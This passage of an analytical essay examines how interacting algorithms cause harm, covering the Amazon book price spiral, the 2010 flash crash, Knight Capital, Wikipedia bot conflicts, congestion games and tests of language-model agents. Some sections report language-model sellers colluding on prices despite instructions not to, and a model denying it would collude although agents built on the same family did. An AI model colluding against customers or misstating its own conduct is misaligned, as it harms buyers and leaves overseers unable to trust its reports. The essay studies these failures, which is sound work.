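This wording does not quite work, because a price war harms the shops, and they are users of their pricing programs. Counting only harm to outsiders would allow too much, including a crash that injured only the two cars' passengers. A better rule would require algorithms to avoid collisions unless outsiders gain from the rivalry.

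That rule works well in the clear cases. It permits the price war but forbids the car crash, which benefits nobody. It also forbids the spiral that pushed a book's price above $23 million, and the drift in Lee's GPT markets, where both sellers and buyers did badly.

Other cases are harder to classify in advance. A price war helps customers at first, but they may end up worse off if it leaves only one seller in business. A program that instantly matches every price cut can keep prices high, even though it looks good for customers. Its rivals have no reason to cut prices if they expect the cut to be matched before they can win any sales.

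Clark and Ershov suggest that regulators could test pricing programs in simulated markets before firms use them, looking for strategies that punish price cuts. This might catch programs like Calvano and colleagues', but it would miss those that reach high prices without punishing anyone. *The Illusion of Collusion* finds that the outcome can depend on early chance events, so the same program may compete in one run and overcharge in the next. Lee finds that it can also depend on which other models are in the market, which a developer may not know.

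Writing the limit into an agent's instructions is not enough either. Lee reports that in the experiments behind *Institutional AI* (2026), telling language-model sellers not to collude did not reduce collusion, whereas outside enforcement did. Asking a model whether it would collude is no more reliable. When Fish and colleagues asked ChatGPT whether it would lead a merchant into collusion, the answer was no, although agents based on the same family of models had kept prices high in their experiments.

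On roads, the limit is easy to state in advance because hardly anyone gains when cars crash. In markets, the principle is clear, but applying it requires knowing the competitive price. Matching prices among Anthropic's agents would be a sign of competition at 10 and of collusion at 15. A regulator could tell the difference in that case because everyone's cost was known. In most real markets, it would have to estimate costs and demand, and keep checking after the programs were in use.

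## What went wrong when deployed algorithms met

Chiodo and Müller attribute collisions between algorithms to ignorance and argue that one party shutting off can be enough to stop them. Their evidence is mainly real and hypothetical incidents. The real incidents support the claim about shutting off better than the claim about ignorance, although in one of them shutting off made things worse.

### The $23 million book

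In 2011, a researcher in Michael Eisen's biology lab looked on Amazon for *The Making of a Fly*, an out-of-print classic. Amazon listed 15 used copies from $35.54 and two new ones, the cheaper at $1,730,045.91, Eisen recounts in *Amazon's $23,698,655.93 book about flies*. Techdirt's *The Infinite Loop Of Algorithmic Pricing On Amazon* quotes him as saying that both new copies were priced at nearly $2.8 million the next day.

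The sellers of the new copies, profnath and bordeebook, both set their prices automatically. Profnath's program charged slightly less than bordeebook, presumably to have the cheapest new copy. Bordeebook's program charged 1.270589 times profnath's price. Eisen, quoted by Gizmodo Australia, said he noticed this because the ratio was exactly the same before and after the prices jumped. He suspected that bordeebook didn't own the book and planned to buy profnath's copy if anyone placed an order, relying on bordeebook's better reputation to charge more.

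Each rule was reasonable on its own, but together they produced no stable price. Suppose one seller charges *a* times the other's price, and the other charges *b* times the first's. Every full round multiplies both prices by *ab*, so a price that starts at *p* reaches *p*(*ab*)ⁿ after *n* rounds. Prices grow without limit if *ab* is greater than 1 and shrink towards zero if it is less than 1.

Chiodo and Müller give profnath's multiplier as 0.9963. Since 0.9963 × 1.270589 is about 1.2659, prices would grow by almost 27% a day. A $20 book would cost about $22 million after 59 daily rounds and pass $23 million in the 60th. The Scholarly Kitchen's *Algorithmic Pricing on Amazon* (2011) gives the multiplier as 0.9983, so the price would grow by a factor of 1.2684 a day and pass $23 million in 59 rounds.

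The recorded prices fit 0.9983 better. When the lab first looked, bordeebook's copy must have cost 1.270589 × $1,730,045.91, or about $2.198 million. Ten rounds at the higher growth rate raise this to $23.7 million, which matches the recorded peak, while the lower rate gives only $23.2 million.

Each program tracked the other's price, but neither seller knew the other's pricing rule, and they don't seem to have watched their own prices either. To stop the growth by undercutting, profnath would have had to charge at least 21% less than bordeebook, which it could not have worked out without knowing bordeebook's multiplier. A price ceiling would have worked without that knowledge. If profnath had capped its price at $100, bordeebook's would have stopped at $127.06.

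On 18 April, when the more expensive copy cost $23,698,655.93, profnath noticed and lowered its own price. Bordeebook's program kept running, but it now added 27% to an ordinary price, so one seller's exit was enough to end the loop. The harm was small because buyers could still get a used copy for about $35, and the sellers lost only the chance to sell a new one.

### The flash crash of 6 May 2010

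On 6 May 2010, the Dow Jones index of large US companies lost about 1,000 points in under five minutes, then recovered almost completely in the next fifteen. No news explained the fall. Nearly $1 trillion in market value temporarily disappeared, according to UC Santa Cruz (2016).

The official account is CFTC and SEC's *Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010* (2010), by staff of the US agencies that regulate futures and shares. *The Flash Crash* (Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues, 2017) reproduces much of its narrative. The official account begins with a mutual fund company that wanted to protect itself against a fall in the value of the shares it held. The company used a program to sell 75,000 E-mini contracts, which follow the S&P 500 share index and were worth about $4.1 billion in total. Each minute, the program aimed to sell 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, whatever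 the price.

This rule makes sense if heavy trading means there are plenty of buyers. But much of the trading was between high-frequency traders, firms whose programs buy and sell extremely quickly and rarely hold much for long. FOW's *Big E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash crash, say regulators* quotes the official finding that these firms traded over 27,000 contracts in about 15 seconds while buying only about 200 more than they sold. They were mostly passing the same contracts back and forth.

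The fund's sales set off more trading between the fast programs, and the fund's program responded by selling more, creating a feedback loop. In a 2014 draft of their paper, Kirilenko and colleagues report that nearly eight times as many contracts were traded per minute during the crash as earlier in the day. A program that sells a fixed share of trading volume would therefore sell nearly eight times as fast.

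Other programs spread the fall to the stock market by buying cheap E-minis and selling shares. Shares in the consulting company Accenture fell from $39.98 to one cent in three minutes and were back at $39.51 a minute later, according to another paper called *The Flash Crash* (Aldrich, Grundfest and Laughlin, 2016).

#### What the traders knew

The traders could see much of what the others were doing. According to Kirilenko and colleagues, the exchange published every completed trade, and the size and price of waiting orders within ten price steps of the last trade. But it did not publish traders' names or the rules their programs followed, so a buyer who saw a wave of selling could not tell whether the seller had bad news or was just following a rule about volume.

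Kirilenko and colleagues examined every E-mini trade on that day and the three days before it, using records that identified each account. They found that high-frequency traders responded to price changes during the fall much as they had on the earlier days, whereas slower market makers changed their behaviour. The fast programs therefore seem to have been behaving normally in unusual conditions. Together, the firms that made a living by buying and reselling within the day never held more than about 6,000 contracts, far too few to absorb a sale of 75,000.

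The 2014 draft is more critical of the high-frequency traders. It concludes that they did not cause the crash but contributed to it by rushing to take the last contracts available at each price, which moved prices against slower traders.

#### The dispute over the cause

Chiodo and Müller partly blame the crash on a trader who placed large orders he intended to cancel, a practice known as spoofing. US authorities charged the trader, Navinder Singh Sarao, in 2015. If he caused the crash, it is a weaker example of algorithms colliding, because it began with one party deliberately misleading the others.

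Aldrich and colleagues think it highly unlikely that he did. Sarao's orders were mostly offers to sell well above the market price. The researchers examined all the E-mini orders to the millisecond and found that imbalances among such distant orders had little or no effect on later prices. They consider the fund's sale, in an already nervous market, a sufficient explanation, but they cannot rule out that his orders affected programs looking for such imbalances.

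In November 2016, after that draft appeared, Sarao admitted manipulating the E-mini on at least 12 days, which according to the CFTC (2016) included the day of the crash. His admission does not establish whether the crash would have happened without him.

The official account did not convince everyone in the industry, according to Euromoney's *Securities trading*. Kirilenko and colleagues note that Nanex, a data company, argued that the fund only placed orders that waited for a buyer, but that later research found half of the fund's orders sold immediately at the best price on offer. Bart Chilton, then a CFTC commissioner, said in *Crash Cart* (2010) that there was "no one culprit".

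#### Why shutting off could make it worse

The fall in the E-mini ended at 2:45:28 p.m., when an automatic safeguard at the Chicago Mercantile Exchange paused trading for five seconds. Traders could still place, change and cancel orders during the pause, but no trades went through. Prices steadied when trading resumed and soon began to rise.

Aldrich and colleagues question whether the pause alone caused the recovery. Reports of trades in a large fund that tracks the S&P 500 had been arriving later and later, so some published prices were out of date. The recovery began just after the delay reached 90 seconds, when the reporting system started to label these trades as late. Perhaps traders returned because they could again tell which prices to trust. Aldrich and colleagues call this explanation tentative and accept that the pause may also have been necessary.

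Either way, the pause came from the exchange, not from one of the traders. On the official account, though, the fund probably could have stopped the crash alone. Misunderstood Finance's *SEC-CFTC Issues Report on May 6, 2010* (2010) reprints the regulators' main lessons, one of which is that automatic sales are especially dangerous when the program ignores prices. An instruction to stop selling after a 2% fall, for example, would have kept the fund's program from pushing prices down further.

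Buyers that shut off made the fall worse because they left fewer buyers to absorb the fund's sales. By the time of the pause, waiting orders to buy E-minis had fallen below 1% of their level at the start of the day. Chiodo and Müller's claim that one party's shut-off is enough therefore holds only if that party is feeding the loop. Here that party was the seller, and cutting it off would have slowed the fall. An exchange-wide pause avoids this difficulty by stopping both sides together.

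Ordinary investors bore some of the harm. More than 20,000 trades, many of them for small investors, went through at prices at least 60% away from prices a few minutes earlier. PLANSPONSOR's *Regulators Release Flash Crash Probe Report* says that the exchanges later cancelled nearly 21,000 trades as erroneous, so they could undo much of the damage. The exchanges also began a trial of pausing trading for five minutes in any S&P 500 share that moved 10% within five minutes.

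### Knight Capital's old code

Knight Capital lost $460 million on 1 August 2012 because one of its servers ran code that the firm had stopped using nine years earlier (SEC, *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC*, 2013). Knight was installing a new program on the eight servers that sent its orders to exchanges, but a technician missed one. When an order carried a certain marker, seven servers started the new program and the eighth started the old one.

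The old program originally counted the shares it bought or sold and stopped when an order was complete. In 2005, Knight moved the counting step to another part of the software and did not retest the old program. So on the eighth server, the program kept sending orders and turned 212 customer orders into over 4 million trades in about 45 minutes.

Chiodo and Müller include Knight as a case in which a few algorithms within one organisation combined in an unintended way. This description has some merit, because Knight's servers responded to the same signal in incompatible ways, as did the driving models that Hammond and colleagues trained on different national customs. Another part of Knight's software detected that the customers' orders were complete but did not pass this information to the servers.

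However, the harm did not depend on anyone else's algorithm, because the old program would have sent far too many orders no matter who was on the other side. The program was also not doing the job its designers had given it, and some traders who dealt with Knight got better prices as a result. This was a malfunction inside one firm, and calling it a collision would mean doing the same for almost any fault in software with more than one part.

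#### Would a cut-off have saved the firm?

Knight is a useful test of Chiodo and Müller's proposed limit of $1 million of trades per minute. They estimate that Knight traded $29 million per minute, so it would have reached the limit in about two seconds.

Knight was trading much faster than that. By the end, it had bought about $3.5 billion more than it had sold of some shares, and sold about $3.15 billion more than it had bought of others. So it must have traded at least $6.65 billion, or about $148 million per minute. At that rate, it would have reached the limit in 0.4 seconds. If its losses had grown in proportion to its trading, it would have lost about $70,000 by then.

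But the limit would also have stopped Knight's ordinary business. According to the SEC, these servers normally handled about 1% or more of all trading in US-listed shares. A 1% share would have stayed below $1 million per minute only if the whole market traded less than $39 billion in a day of six and a half hours. The real total was several times higher.

A limit on the shares the firm is left holding would work better, because a firm that is only carrying out customers' orders passes the shares on. Knight already had such a limit, set at $2 million for the account where the unexplained trades accumulated. At $148 million per minute, the account would have reached that limit in under a second. But nobody had linked the limit to anything that could stop the orders. Senior staff saw the position growing on a monitoring screen that did not display the limits or send alerts. Knight's systems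 had also sent staff 97 emails about the error before the market opened, but nobody acted on them.

The SEC points to an even simpler check, comparing the orders leaving the servers with those coming in. This would have caught the fault almost immediately and, like the limit on holdings, requires no knowledge of other traders.

An SEC rule already required firms like Knight to block orders that exceeded preset financial limits, but it did not prevent the loss. Knight paid $12 million to settle the charges, in what the SEC called its first enforcement action under the rule. So regulators who require cut-offs, as Chiodo and Müller suggest, would also have to check that firms have connected them.

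### Bots that undo each other's edits

Wikipedia lets approved programs, known as bots, edit its articles. *Even Good Bots Fight* (Tsvetkova, García-Gavilanes and colleagues, 2016) studied 13 language editions from 2001 to 2010 and counted reverts, edits that undo someone else's change by restoring an earlier version of the page. On the English edition, the average bot reverted other bots 105 times in ten years, while the average for humans was 3. Bots make far more edits than people do, and a smaller share of their edits are reverts. But some pairs of bots kept reverting each other for years.

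Tsvetkova and colleagues suggested that Wikipedia's bots undid each other's work because people created them individually, with no formal way to coordinate with other owners. If so, Wikipedia would be strong evidence for Chiodo and Müller's view of collisions, since hundreds of programs meant to help would have clashed because nobody had an overview.

Geiger and Halfaker (2017), in *Operationalizing Conflict and Cooperation between Automated Software Agents in Wikipedia*, checked what the bots were doing. In one case, a page titled "Japan-United States relations" only forwarded readers to the main article, whose title had a longer dash. A person renamed the main article, and a bot called Xqbot updated the forwarding page to match. Seven months later, another person changed the name back, and DarknessBot updated the forwarding page again. This restored the version from before Xqbot's edit,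 so it counted as a revert. But the two bots had the same task and used the same code, so any disagreement was between the people who renamed the article.

Geiger and Halfaker found 561,936 reverts between bots in articles across seven languages. In 93.9% of cases, the reverted bot never reverted the other bot on the same page. They sorted the reverts by type, using the bots' descriptions of their edits, and concluded that at most 4% were conflicts. Counting only repeated reverts within 180 days gave a narrower estimate of about 0.5%, or roughly 3,000 reverts.

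These descriptions can be wrong, because a faulty bot may record what it was supposed to do rather than what it did. Geiger and Halfaker checked samples of the edits to guard against this. Both had worked for the foundation that runs Wikipedia, which gave them expert knowledge but perhaps also a sympathetic view of its bots. Even so, it is hard to dispute their main correction, that one program undoing another's work may be how the two do a job together. For example, one bot adds a notice that a page is locked, and another removes it after the lock expires.

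#### The real fights

Some of the fights were genuine. Mathbot maintained lists of mathematical topics and wrote links in a longer form than necessary. FrescoBot shortened them every month or two, and Mathbot restored the longer form in its next daily update. The two bots reverted each other 41 times between April 2010 and October 2012, although their developers had no real disagreement. The fight ended when someone pointed it out and a developer fixed the problem.

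In July 2016, CyberBot II was supposed to add archived copies to references whose links no longer worked, but a bug made it delete part of the reference instead. AnomieBOT, which repaired broken references, put the missing part back, and CyberBot II deleted it again. They reverted each other 396 times on 15 pages, including 41 times on one page in four days, until CyberBot II's developer switched it off and fixed the bug. The two bots came into conflict even though their developers had designed them to work together, which counts against the idea that systems must learn to avoid harming each other before they can cooperate.

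Ignorance only partly explains these fights. Every edit was public, so either developer could have found the other bot and seen what it was doing. Mathbot and FrescoBot kept fighting for two and a half years because nobody looked. Once someone did, one developer could end the fight without the other's help.

A third dispute was harder to end because the developers wanted different things. Mathbot also linked to pages that Wikipedia's guidelines said articles should not link to directly. Its developer found these links useful and asked the owners of the bots that removed them to make an exception, but they refused. Everyone knew what the bots were doing by then, but that did not settle the conflict. Dozens of editors debated the issue for two months, writing 17,500 words, before they agreed that Mathbot would follow the guidelines in articles and keep separate lists elsewhere.

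Wikipedia may also be an unusually safe environment. A committee has to approve each bot's task in advance, and any administrator can block a bot that misbehaves. These rules resemble the registers and licences that Chiodo and Müller propose, but we can't tell how many fights the rules prevent without comparing Wikipedia to a similar site that lacks them.

### Chargers that start at the same moment

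Chiodo and Müller's electricity example is a prediction. Suppose several power companies can each switch on their customers' car chargers and appliances overnight, when electricity is cheap. If every company calculates that 2 a.m. is the best time because demand is low, demand will jump at 2 a.m. and may destabilise the grid. Britain already has a version of this problem, known as TV pickup, when viewers switch on their kettles at the end of a popular programme, but engineers can anticipate those surges from the television schedule.

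Telling the companies about each other might not help. If each knew that the others planned to start at 2 a.m., all might move to 3 a.m. and cause the same surge. They need some way to choose different times.

Britain's Electric Vehicles (Smart Charge Points) Regulations 2021 require new home and workplace chargers to wait for a random period, of up to ten minutes by default, before they start at a scheduled time. If 100,000 cars drawing 7 kilowatts each were due to start charging at 2 a.m., demand would jump by 700 megawatts at once without the delay. With the delay, demand would still rise by 700 megawatts in total, but at about 70 megawatts a minute over ten minutes, which would give power stations time to respond.

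This delay is purely one-sided avoidance, since a charger needs no information about any other charger. A station on the ALOHA radio network could gain a great deal by breaking the random waiting rule, whereas a driver who is asleep loses almost nothing when charging starts at 2:07 instead of 2:00. But drivers and power companies gain little from the delay themselves, because the harm it prevents would fall on everyone connected to the grid, which is a good reason to require it by law.

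As with the programs that overloaded a shared server, adding the delay to only some chargers would still leave a surge. If 70% of the chargers had the delay, the other 30% would start together, and demand would jump by 210 megawatts. A single company's shut-off wouldn't be enough either, unless that company controlled most of the chargers.

### Self-driving cars that get in each other's way

The example of two cars swerving into each other is also hypothetical. Chiodo and Müller point out that developers have trained self-driving cars mostly on roads with human drivers, so the cars have had little training with each other.

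In August 2024, Waymo's driverless taxis kept neighbours of a San Francisco parking lot awake by honking at each other in the early morning. Waymo had programmed the taxis to honk when another vehicle reversed towards them. This is useful on a street, but vehicles in a crowded lot reverse towards each other constantly. The taxis had detected each other correctly. Waymo ended the noise by changing the software.

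In December 2025, a power cut in San Francisco put out many traffic lights, and some of Waymo's taxis stopped and blocked junctions. The cars could treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, but they sometimes asked a remote worker to confirm it was safe before going. According to Waymo, so many cars asked at once that the answers were delayed. As with the chargers, the problem arose because many systems made the same reasonable choice at the same time, and two cars alone could not have caused it.

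Waymo could fix both problems in all its cars because it controlled them. Two manufacturers whose cars obstructed each other would first have to work out which of them should change.

The table lists the cases by what each system could observe and what ended or limited the harm.

| Case | What each system was for | What it could observe of the others | Who bore the harm | What ended or limited it |
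|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon book, 2011 | Undercut a rival; resell at a mark-up | The other's price, but not its rule | The two sellers, slightly | One seller lowered its price |
| Flash crash, 2010 | Sell a large holding; profit from fast trading | Orders and trades, but not names or rules | Investors who traded at extreme prices | A pause by the exchange, perhaps with clearer price data |
| Knight Capital, 2012 (one firm's malfunction) | Carry out customers' orders | Not relevant to the fault | Mostly Knight | Knight stopped the orders after 45 minutes |
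| Mathbot and FrescoBot, 2010–2012 | Maintain lists; tidy links | A public record of every edit | Wikipedia, slightly | One developer's fix |
| CyberBot II and AnomieBOT, 2016 | Archive references; repair references | A public record of every edit | Readers of 15 pages | One developer switched off a bot |
| Car chargers (predicted) | Charge when electricity is cheap | Nothing | Everyone on the grid | A random delay in each charger |
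| Waymo parking lot, 2024 | Avoid being hit by reversing cars | Nearby cars' movements | Neighbours | A software change by the company |
| Waymo in a power cut, 2025 | Cross junctions safely | Nearby cars, but not the queue for remote help | Other road users | Answers from remote workers |

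## Whether algorithms that know about each other still do harm

Chiodo and Müller's argument starts with algorithms that cannot recognise each other or communicate. If ignorance caused most collisions, a register or a shared protocol should prevent most of them. Game-theoretic models in which every player knows all about the game and the other players can test this, because any harm in them must have a cause other than ignorance.

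### Braess's paradox

In 1968, the mathematician Dietrich Braess showed that opening a new road can slow down every driver. The textbook chapter *Modeling Network Traffic Using Game Theory* (Easley and Kleinberg, 2012) uses a well-known version in which 4,000 drivers travel from the same start to the same destination.

One route goes through town A and the other through town B. The road from the start to A takes T/100 minutes when T drivers use it, and the road from A to the destination always takes 45 minutes. The route through B has the same two kinds of road in the opposite order. The drivers split evenly, and each journey takes 20 + 45 = 65 minutes.

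Now the city opens a link from A to B that takes no time to cross. Drivers can use it to combine the two roads whose travel times depend on traffic. The first driver to try this takes about 20 + 20 = 40 minutes, so others follow. Once all 4,000 use the link, each of those roads takes 40 minutes and the journey takes 80. A driver who returns to an old route takes 40 + 45 = 85 minutes, so nobody gains by switching back alone. The link adds 15 minutes to each driver's journey, or 1,000 hours in total.

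More information would not help the drivers. A road whose travel time depends on traffic takes at most 40 minutes, even with everyone on it, while the alternative always takes 45. So using the link is best whatever the others do, like defecting in a prisoner's dilemma. The drivers could agree to avoid the link, but any one of them could then save about 25 minutes by breaking the agreement.

*Inequality in Congestion Games with Learning Agents* (2026) describes the paradox as neither rare nor anomalous and cites evidence from New York, Boston and Seoul. In Seoul, traffic sped up after the city removed an expressway. Such cases are hard to interpret because some people stop making a trip when a road closes, which also reduces congestion. Laboratory evidence is easier to interpret. In 2009, Rapoport and colleagues found the paradox in an experiment with 18 people choosing routes. *The Effect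 of State Representation on LLM Agent Behavior* (2025) adapts that experiment for language-model agents.

### The price of anarchy

The drivers are playing a congestion game, in which the cost of an option depends on how many players choose it. The price of anarchy measures how much the players lose by choosing independently. It is the total cost in the worst Nash equilibrium divided by the lowest possible total cost.

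A planner could get the average slightly below 65 minutes by sending 500 drivers over the link and 1,750 along each old route. The two roads whose travel times depend on traffic would then carry 2,250 drivers each and take 22.5 minutes. Journeys over the link would take 45 minutes and the others 67.5, for an average of about 64.7. The price of anarchy is therefore 80/64.7, or about 1.24.

Roughgarden and Tardos (2001), in *How Bad is Selfish Routing?*, proved that when drivers choose their own fastest routes, their total travel time is at most 4/3 of the lowest possible total, provided that delays rise linearly with traffic and each driver is a negligible part of it. A version of Braess's network reaches this limit, with journeys that take 1.5 units of time without the extra link and 2 with it. If there are only a few drivers and each noticeably affects the delays, the limit rises from 4/3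 to 2.5.

When delays rise more steeply, there is no limit to how many times longer the average trip can take than it needs to. Suppose one road always takes an hour and another takes x⁵⁰ hours, where x is the share of drivers using it. The second road never takes more than an hour, so everyone uses it and takes an hour. If a tenth of the drivers took the first road instead, the rest would arrive in about 19 seconds, and the average would fall to just over six minutes. Many computer systems resemble the second road, because they respond quickly until they are almost full.

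Roughgarden and Tardos also proved a weaker guarantee that covers these cases. When drivers choose their routes independently, their total delay is never more than the lowest possible total for twice as much traffic.

#### Tolls and assigned routes

Drivers choose routes that are bad for the group because each ignores the delay they cause others. When T drivers use a road whose travel time depends on traffic, an extra driver delays each of them by 1/100 of a minute, or T/100 minutes in total. A toll equal to the value of that total delay makes drivers take it into account.

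Under the planner's solution, T is 2,250, so the toll on each of those roads is worth 22.5 minutes. A journey over the link then takes 45 minutes of driving plus tolls worth another 45 minutes, while an old route takes 67.5 minutes plus tolls worth 22.5. Both total 90 minutes, so no driver gains by changing route.

But 90 is more than the 80 minutes drivers spent without tolls, so they benefit only if they get the toll money back, for instance through lower taxes. A toll on the link alone avoids this problem. If the toll is worth slightly more than 25 minutes, nobody uses the link or pays the toll, and everyone's trip takes 65 minutes.

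The planner could instead assign each driver a route. This is easy if one company controls all the cars. Independent drivers might not obey, because those assigned an old route could save about 22.5 minutes by taking the link. Tolls and assigned routes both work without the drivers recognising or talking to each other, but someone needs the power to impose them.

### When a warning makes congestion worse

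Sharing information can even create a problem where standard theory predicts none. In *Warned alike, AI agents avoid the less-crowded road while people take it*, Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari (2026) had 50 agents based on a small GPT model choose between two identical roads every day. A journey took 20 minutes plus 80 minutes multiplied by the share of agents on the same road. An even split gives everyone a 60-minute journey and is a Nash equilibrium, so the price of anarchy is 1.

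Each agent remembered its own recent journeys. The researchers varied what else the agents learned each day.

| Daily message to all agents | Typical average journey |
|---|---|
| None | 96 minutes |
| Yesterday's travel times on both roads | 71 minutes |
| A tip naming the less crowded road | 64 minutes |
| The same tip, with a warning that others may follow it | 95 minutes |

Without a message, almost all the agents switched roads every day, so the crowd moved back and forth. With the warning, about 96% stayed on one road, apparently because they expected the others to leave it. When 47 agents used one road and three used the other, an agent on the crowded road could have cut its journey from 95 minutes to 26 if it alone had switched. The pattern continued for 100 rounds.

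Groups of 20 people who received the same tip and warning stayed close to an even split. In groups of 15 agents and five people, the people increasingly took the road the agents avoided. The people averaged 44 minutes, while the agents averaged 80.

The effect depends on the model and on how many agents receive the warning. Agents from two other model families also became less likely to follow the tip after a warning, but they did not lock onto one road. Neither did the original model when it reasoned before choosing. In groups of 20 agents, warning five and giving the rest yesterday's travel times cut the average journey from 71 minutes to 65. The warning did the most harm when similar agents all received it and reacted in the same way.

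Remembering more can also reduce cooperation. In *The Memory Curse* (2026), the model GPT-OSS-20B cooperated in 99% of prisoner's dilemma choices when it could see one past round, but in only 25% when it could see 80. Three other models cooperated almost every time, however many rounds they could see.

### A queue with 2.4 million requests

Anthropic found a more extreme case of congestion in August 2026, when it asked agents to manage job queues on a system with limited capacity. The agents had no other way to coordinate, so they wrote programs that requested a place for their jobs 30 times a second. In one run, the system received 2.4 million requests and accepted 117 jobs.

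Each agent had a reason to ask more often, because an extra request took little effort and might get its job accepted. But the extra requests crowded out everyone else's, much as an extra driver slows traffic. The price of anarchy for this run is unknown, because Anthropic does not report how many jobs the system could have accepted with better planning. Charging for requests or limiting each agent to a few per minute should help, whether or not the agents know about each other.

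The experiment does not show whether communication would have solved the problem. Anthropic suggests a forum where agents could agree on rules, but says its success would depend on the agents' instructions and willingness to collaborate. In another Anthropic experiment, agents that could talk while playing a repeated prisoner's dilemma all settled on the same strategy and defected at the same time, which sharply reduced their scores.

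Similar congestion has affected real websites. *Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models* (Piche, Muqeeth and colleagues, 2025) cites a case in which programs collecting training data for language models overwhelmed small sites that host software code. None of the programs' owners wanted this, since they couldn't download anything from a site that was down.

Adding capacity is another remedy. In *Increasing intelligence in AI agents can worsen collective outcomes* (2026), agents decided whether to use a shared resource without knowing its capacity or how many other agents there were. Using a mixture of models and letting them learn made overloads more common when the resource was scarce, but almost eliminated them when it was abundant. So variety does not always help, even though similarity caused trouble on Ezaki and colleagues' two roads.

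### Learning to fight over apples

In all these games, cooperating means making a simple choice, such as which road to take. In practice, an algorithm may have to learn a complicated skill before it can cooperate or do harm. *Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning in Sequential Social Dilemmas* (Leibo, Zambaldi and colleagues, 2017) introduced games that include this learning, called sequential social dilemmas. These games unfold over many steps, and cooperative and selfish patterns of behaviour in them produce payoffs like those of a prisoner's dilemma, Chicken or a stag hunt.

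In their Gathering game, two agents collect apples for one point each. They can also fire a beam, and an agent that is hit twice disappears for a while. Hitting a rival earns no points, but while the rival is gone, the attacker has all the apples to itself. The agents used Q-learning, like Calvano and colleagues' pricing programs, but with a neural network instead of a table of scores.

After 40 million steps of training, the agents attacked more often if apples grew back slowly or if a hit removed the rival for longer. When apples were plentiful, they mostly left each other alone. The agents could see each other, but each treated the other as part of its surroundings and did not account for the other's learning.

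Agents with larger neural networks attacked more. Hitting a moving target is a harder skill than gathering peacefully, which requires almost no attention to the rival. But Leibo and colleagues found that larger networks cooperated more in Wolfpack, a game in which two wolves score more if they are close together when one catches the prey. Cooperation was the harder skill in that game.

These results support the view that avoiding harm takes fewer abilities than cooperating. But in Gathering, the agents hardly had to learn to avoid harm. When their rate of attack changed during training, it almost always rose, so they mainly learned to do harm.

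Giving more weight to future rewards can support cooperation in a repeated prisoner's dilemma, but in Gathering it made attacks more likely, because an attack takes time now and yields apples later.

#### What newer work finds

Language models can have this problem too, even though they start with many human habits of cooperation. Piche and colleagues trained them on a repeated prisoner's dilemma and two games about dividing items. They used reinforcement learning, which makes a model more likely to repeat actions that earned a reward, and rewarded each agent only for its own results. The agents became greedy in all three games, including one in which they could send each other messages.

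Piche and colleagues got better results with Advantage Alignment, a method that adds a term to each training update. If an agent has recently done better than expected, the term encourages actions that help the other agent, and if it has done worse, actions that hurt the other agent. The resulting agents cooperated with each other and punished greedy partners, somewhat like tit for tat. A greedy agent trained against one of them learned to cooperate.

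The training needs information about both agents' rewards, which a developer can get by training an agent against copies of itself. After training, the agent sees only what an ordinary player would see. This is good evidence that learning to respond to harm can help agents cooperate, although the method teaches both at once instead of teaching agents to avoid harm first.

The underlying incentives remain in newer tests. In one game in *OpenSocialJax* (2026), five agents based on GPT-6-Luna share apples that grow only if someone cleans. An agent that leaves the cleaning to the other four earns more than it would if all five cleaned. But if nobody else cleans, even a selfish agent earns more by cleaning. The researchers told each agent which role to play, so these results show what the game rewards, not what the model would choose.

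### Models that can read the whole situation

A written scenario can describe to a language model what both sides want and what will happen if they fail to cooperate. In *GT-HarmBench*, Cobben, Huang and colleagues (2026) tested 15 models on such scenarios. They used GPT-5.1 to match risks from the MIT AI Risk Repository, a catalogue of over 1,600 entries, to six two-player games, write a story for each match and remove unsuitable ones. The first version, released in February 2026, had 2,009 scenarios. The revised version has 1,535.

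In one scenario, a defence minister has to choose between accepting limits on autonomous weapons and racing ahead, while a rival country faces the same choice. Each model played both sides, and the researchers counted how often it reached the outcome with the highest total payoff.

| Game | Source of difficulty | Scenarios | Best total reached |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma | Each side gains by defecting | 490 | 47% |
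| Chicken | Each side wants the other to give way | 379 | 77% |
| Stag hunt | Cooperating is risky without trust | 317 | 57% |
| Coordination | Both sides must pick the same option | 180 | 80% |
| Battle of the sexes | As above, but they prefer different options | 141 | 47% |
| No conflict | None | 28 | 100% |

Overall, the models reached the best total in 61% of scenarios. Claude Opus 4.5 did so in 87% and Qwen3 30B in 33%, but more capable models were not consistently better. All the models date from 2025 or earlier. The results probably overstate how well different models would do together, since scores were six points lower on average in mixed pairs.

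Making the payoffs clearer did not help. When Cobben and colleagues added exact payoffs to the stories, the models reached the highest combined payoff less often in the prisoner's dilemma and Chicken, by an average of 10.6 percentage points. When they removed the stories and left only the numbers, both sides defected, which is the Nash equilibrium, in 91% of prisoner's dilemmas.

They also tested whether adding text to the scenarios would improve the results. Describing a trusted mediator who privately advised both sides worked best, adding 31 points to an average of 62% across six models. Describing a binding contract added only three. Models may respond differently to a real mediator or contract than to a description of one.

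In Chicken, telling the models about messages raised the share of games that ended in a crash from 6% to 26%, and telling them about contracts raised it to 38%. Models that expected the other side to swerve often drove straight ahead, as Aumann's analysis would predict. Communication can therefore cause a collision if it leads each side to expect the other to give way but does not bind either of them.

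### Why informed parties may still fight

Agents with full information and almost identical goals can still end up with the worst possible outcome. *Foundations of Cooperative AI* (Conitzer and Oesterheld, 2023) describes two AI agents that each supply half of a service. Each chooses a quality from 0 to 7, and the service is only as good as its worse half. An agent's payoff is the quality of the service, plus 4 if its own half is worse than the other's or 2 if the two halves are equal.

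If both choose 7, each gets 9. An agent that drops to 6 gets 6 + 4 = 10, and the other then does best by dropping to 5. This continues until both choose 0, the only equilibrium, and get 2 each. Adding more quality levels can bring the agents' goals arbitrarily close to perfect alignment without changing this result. Chin and colleagues' condition that goals be "sufficiently" aligned may therefore be very hard to meet.

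Clifton's *When would AGIs engage in conflict?* lists the reasons why rational parties might fight even though they would all prefer some other outcome. The list builds on political scientist James Fearon's work on the causes of war. The paper is about AGIs, AI systems with broad abilities at or above human level, but the reasoning also applies to people and simpler algorithms.

#### Private information

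Parties that know about each other may still not know how strong the other is or how much it is willing to lose. Suppose A and B both want something worth 100. If they fight, the winner takes all of it and each side loses 10. B is either strong, with an 80% chance of winning a fight, or weak, with a 20% chance. B knows which it is, but A thinks the two are equally likely. A can make one demand, and B must either accept it or fight.

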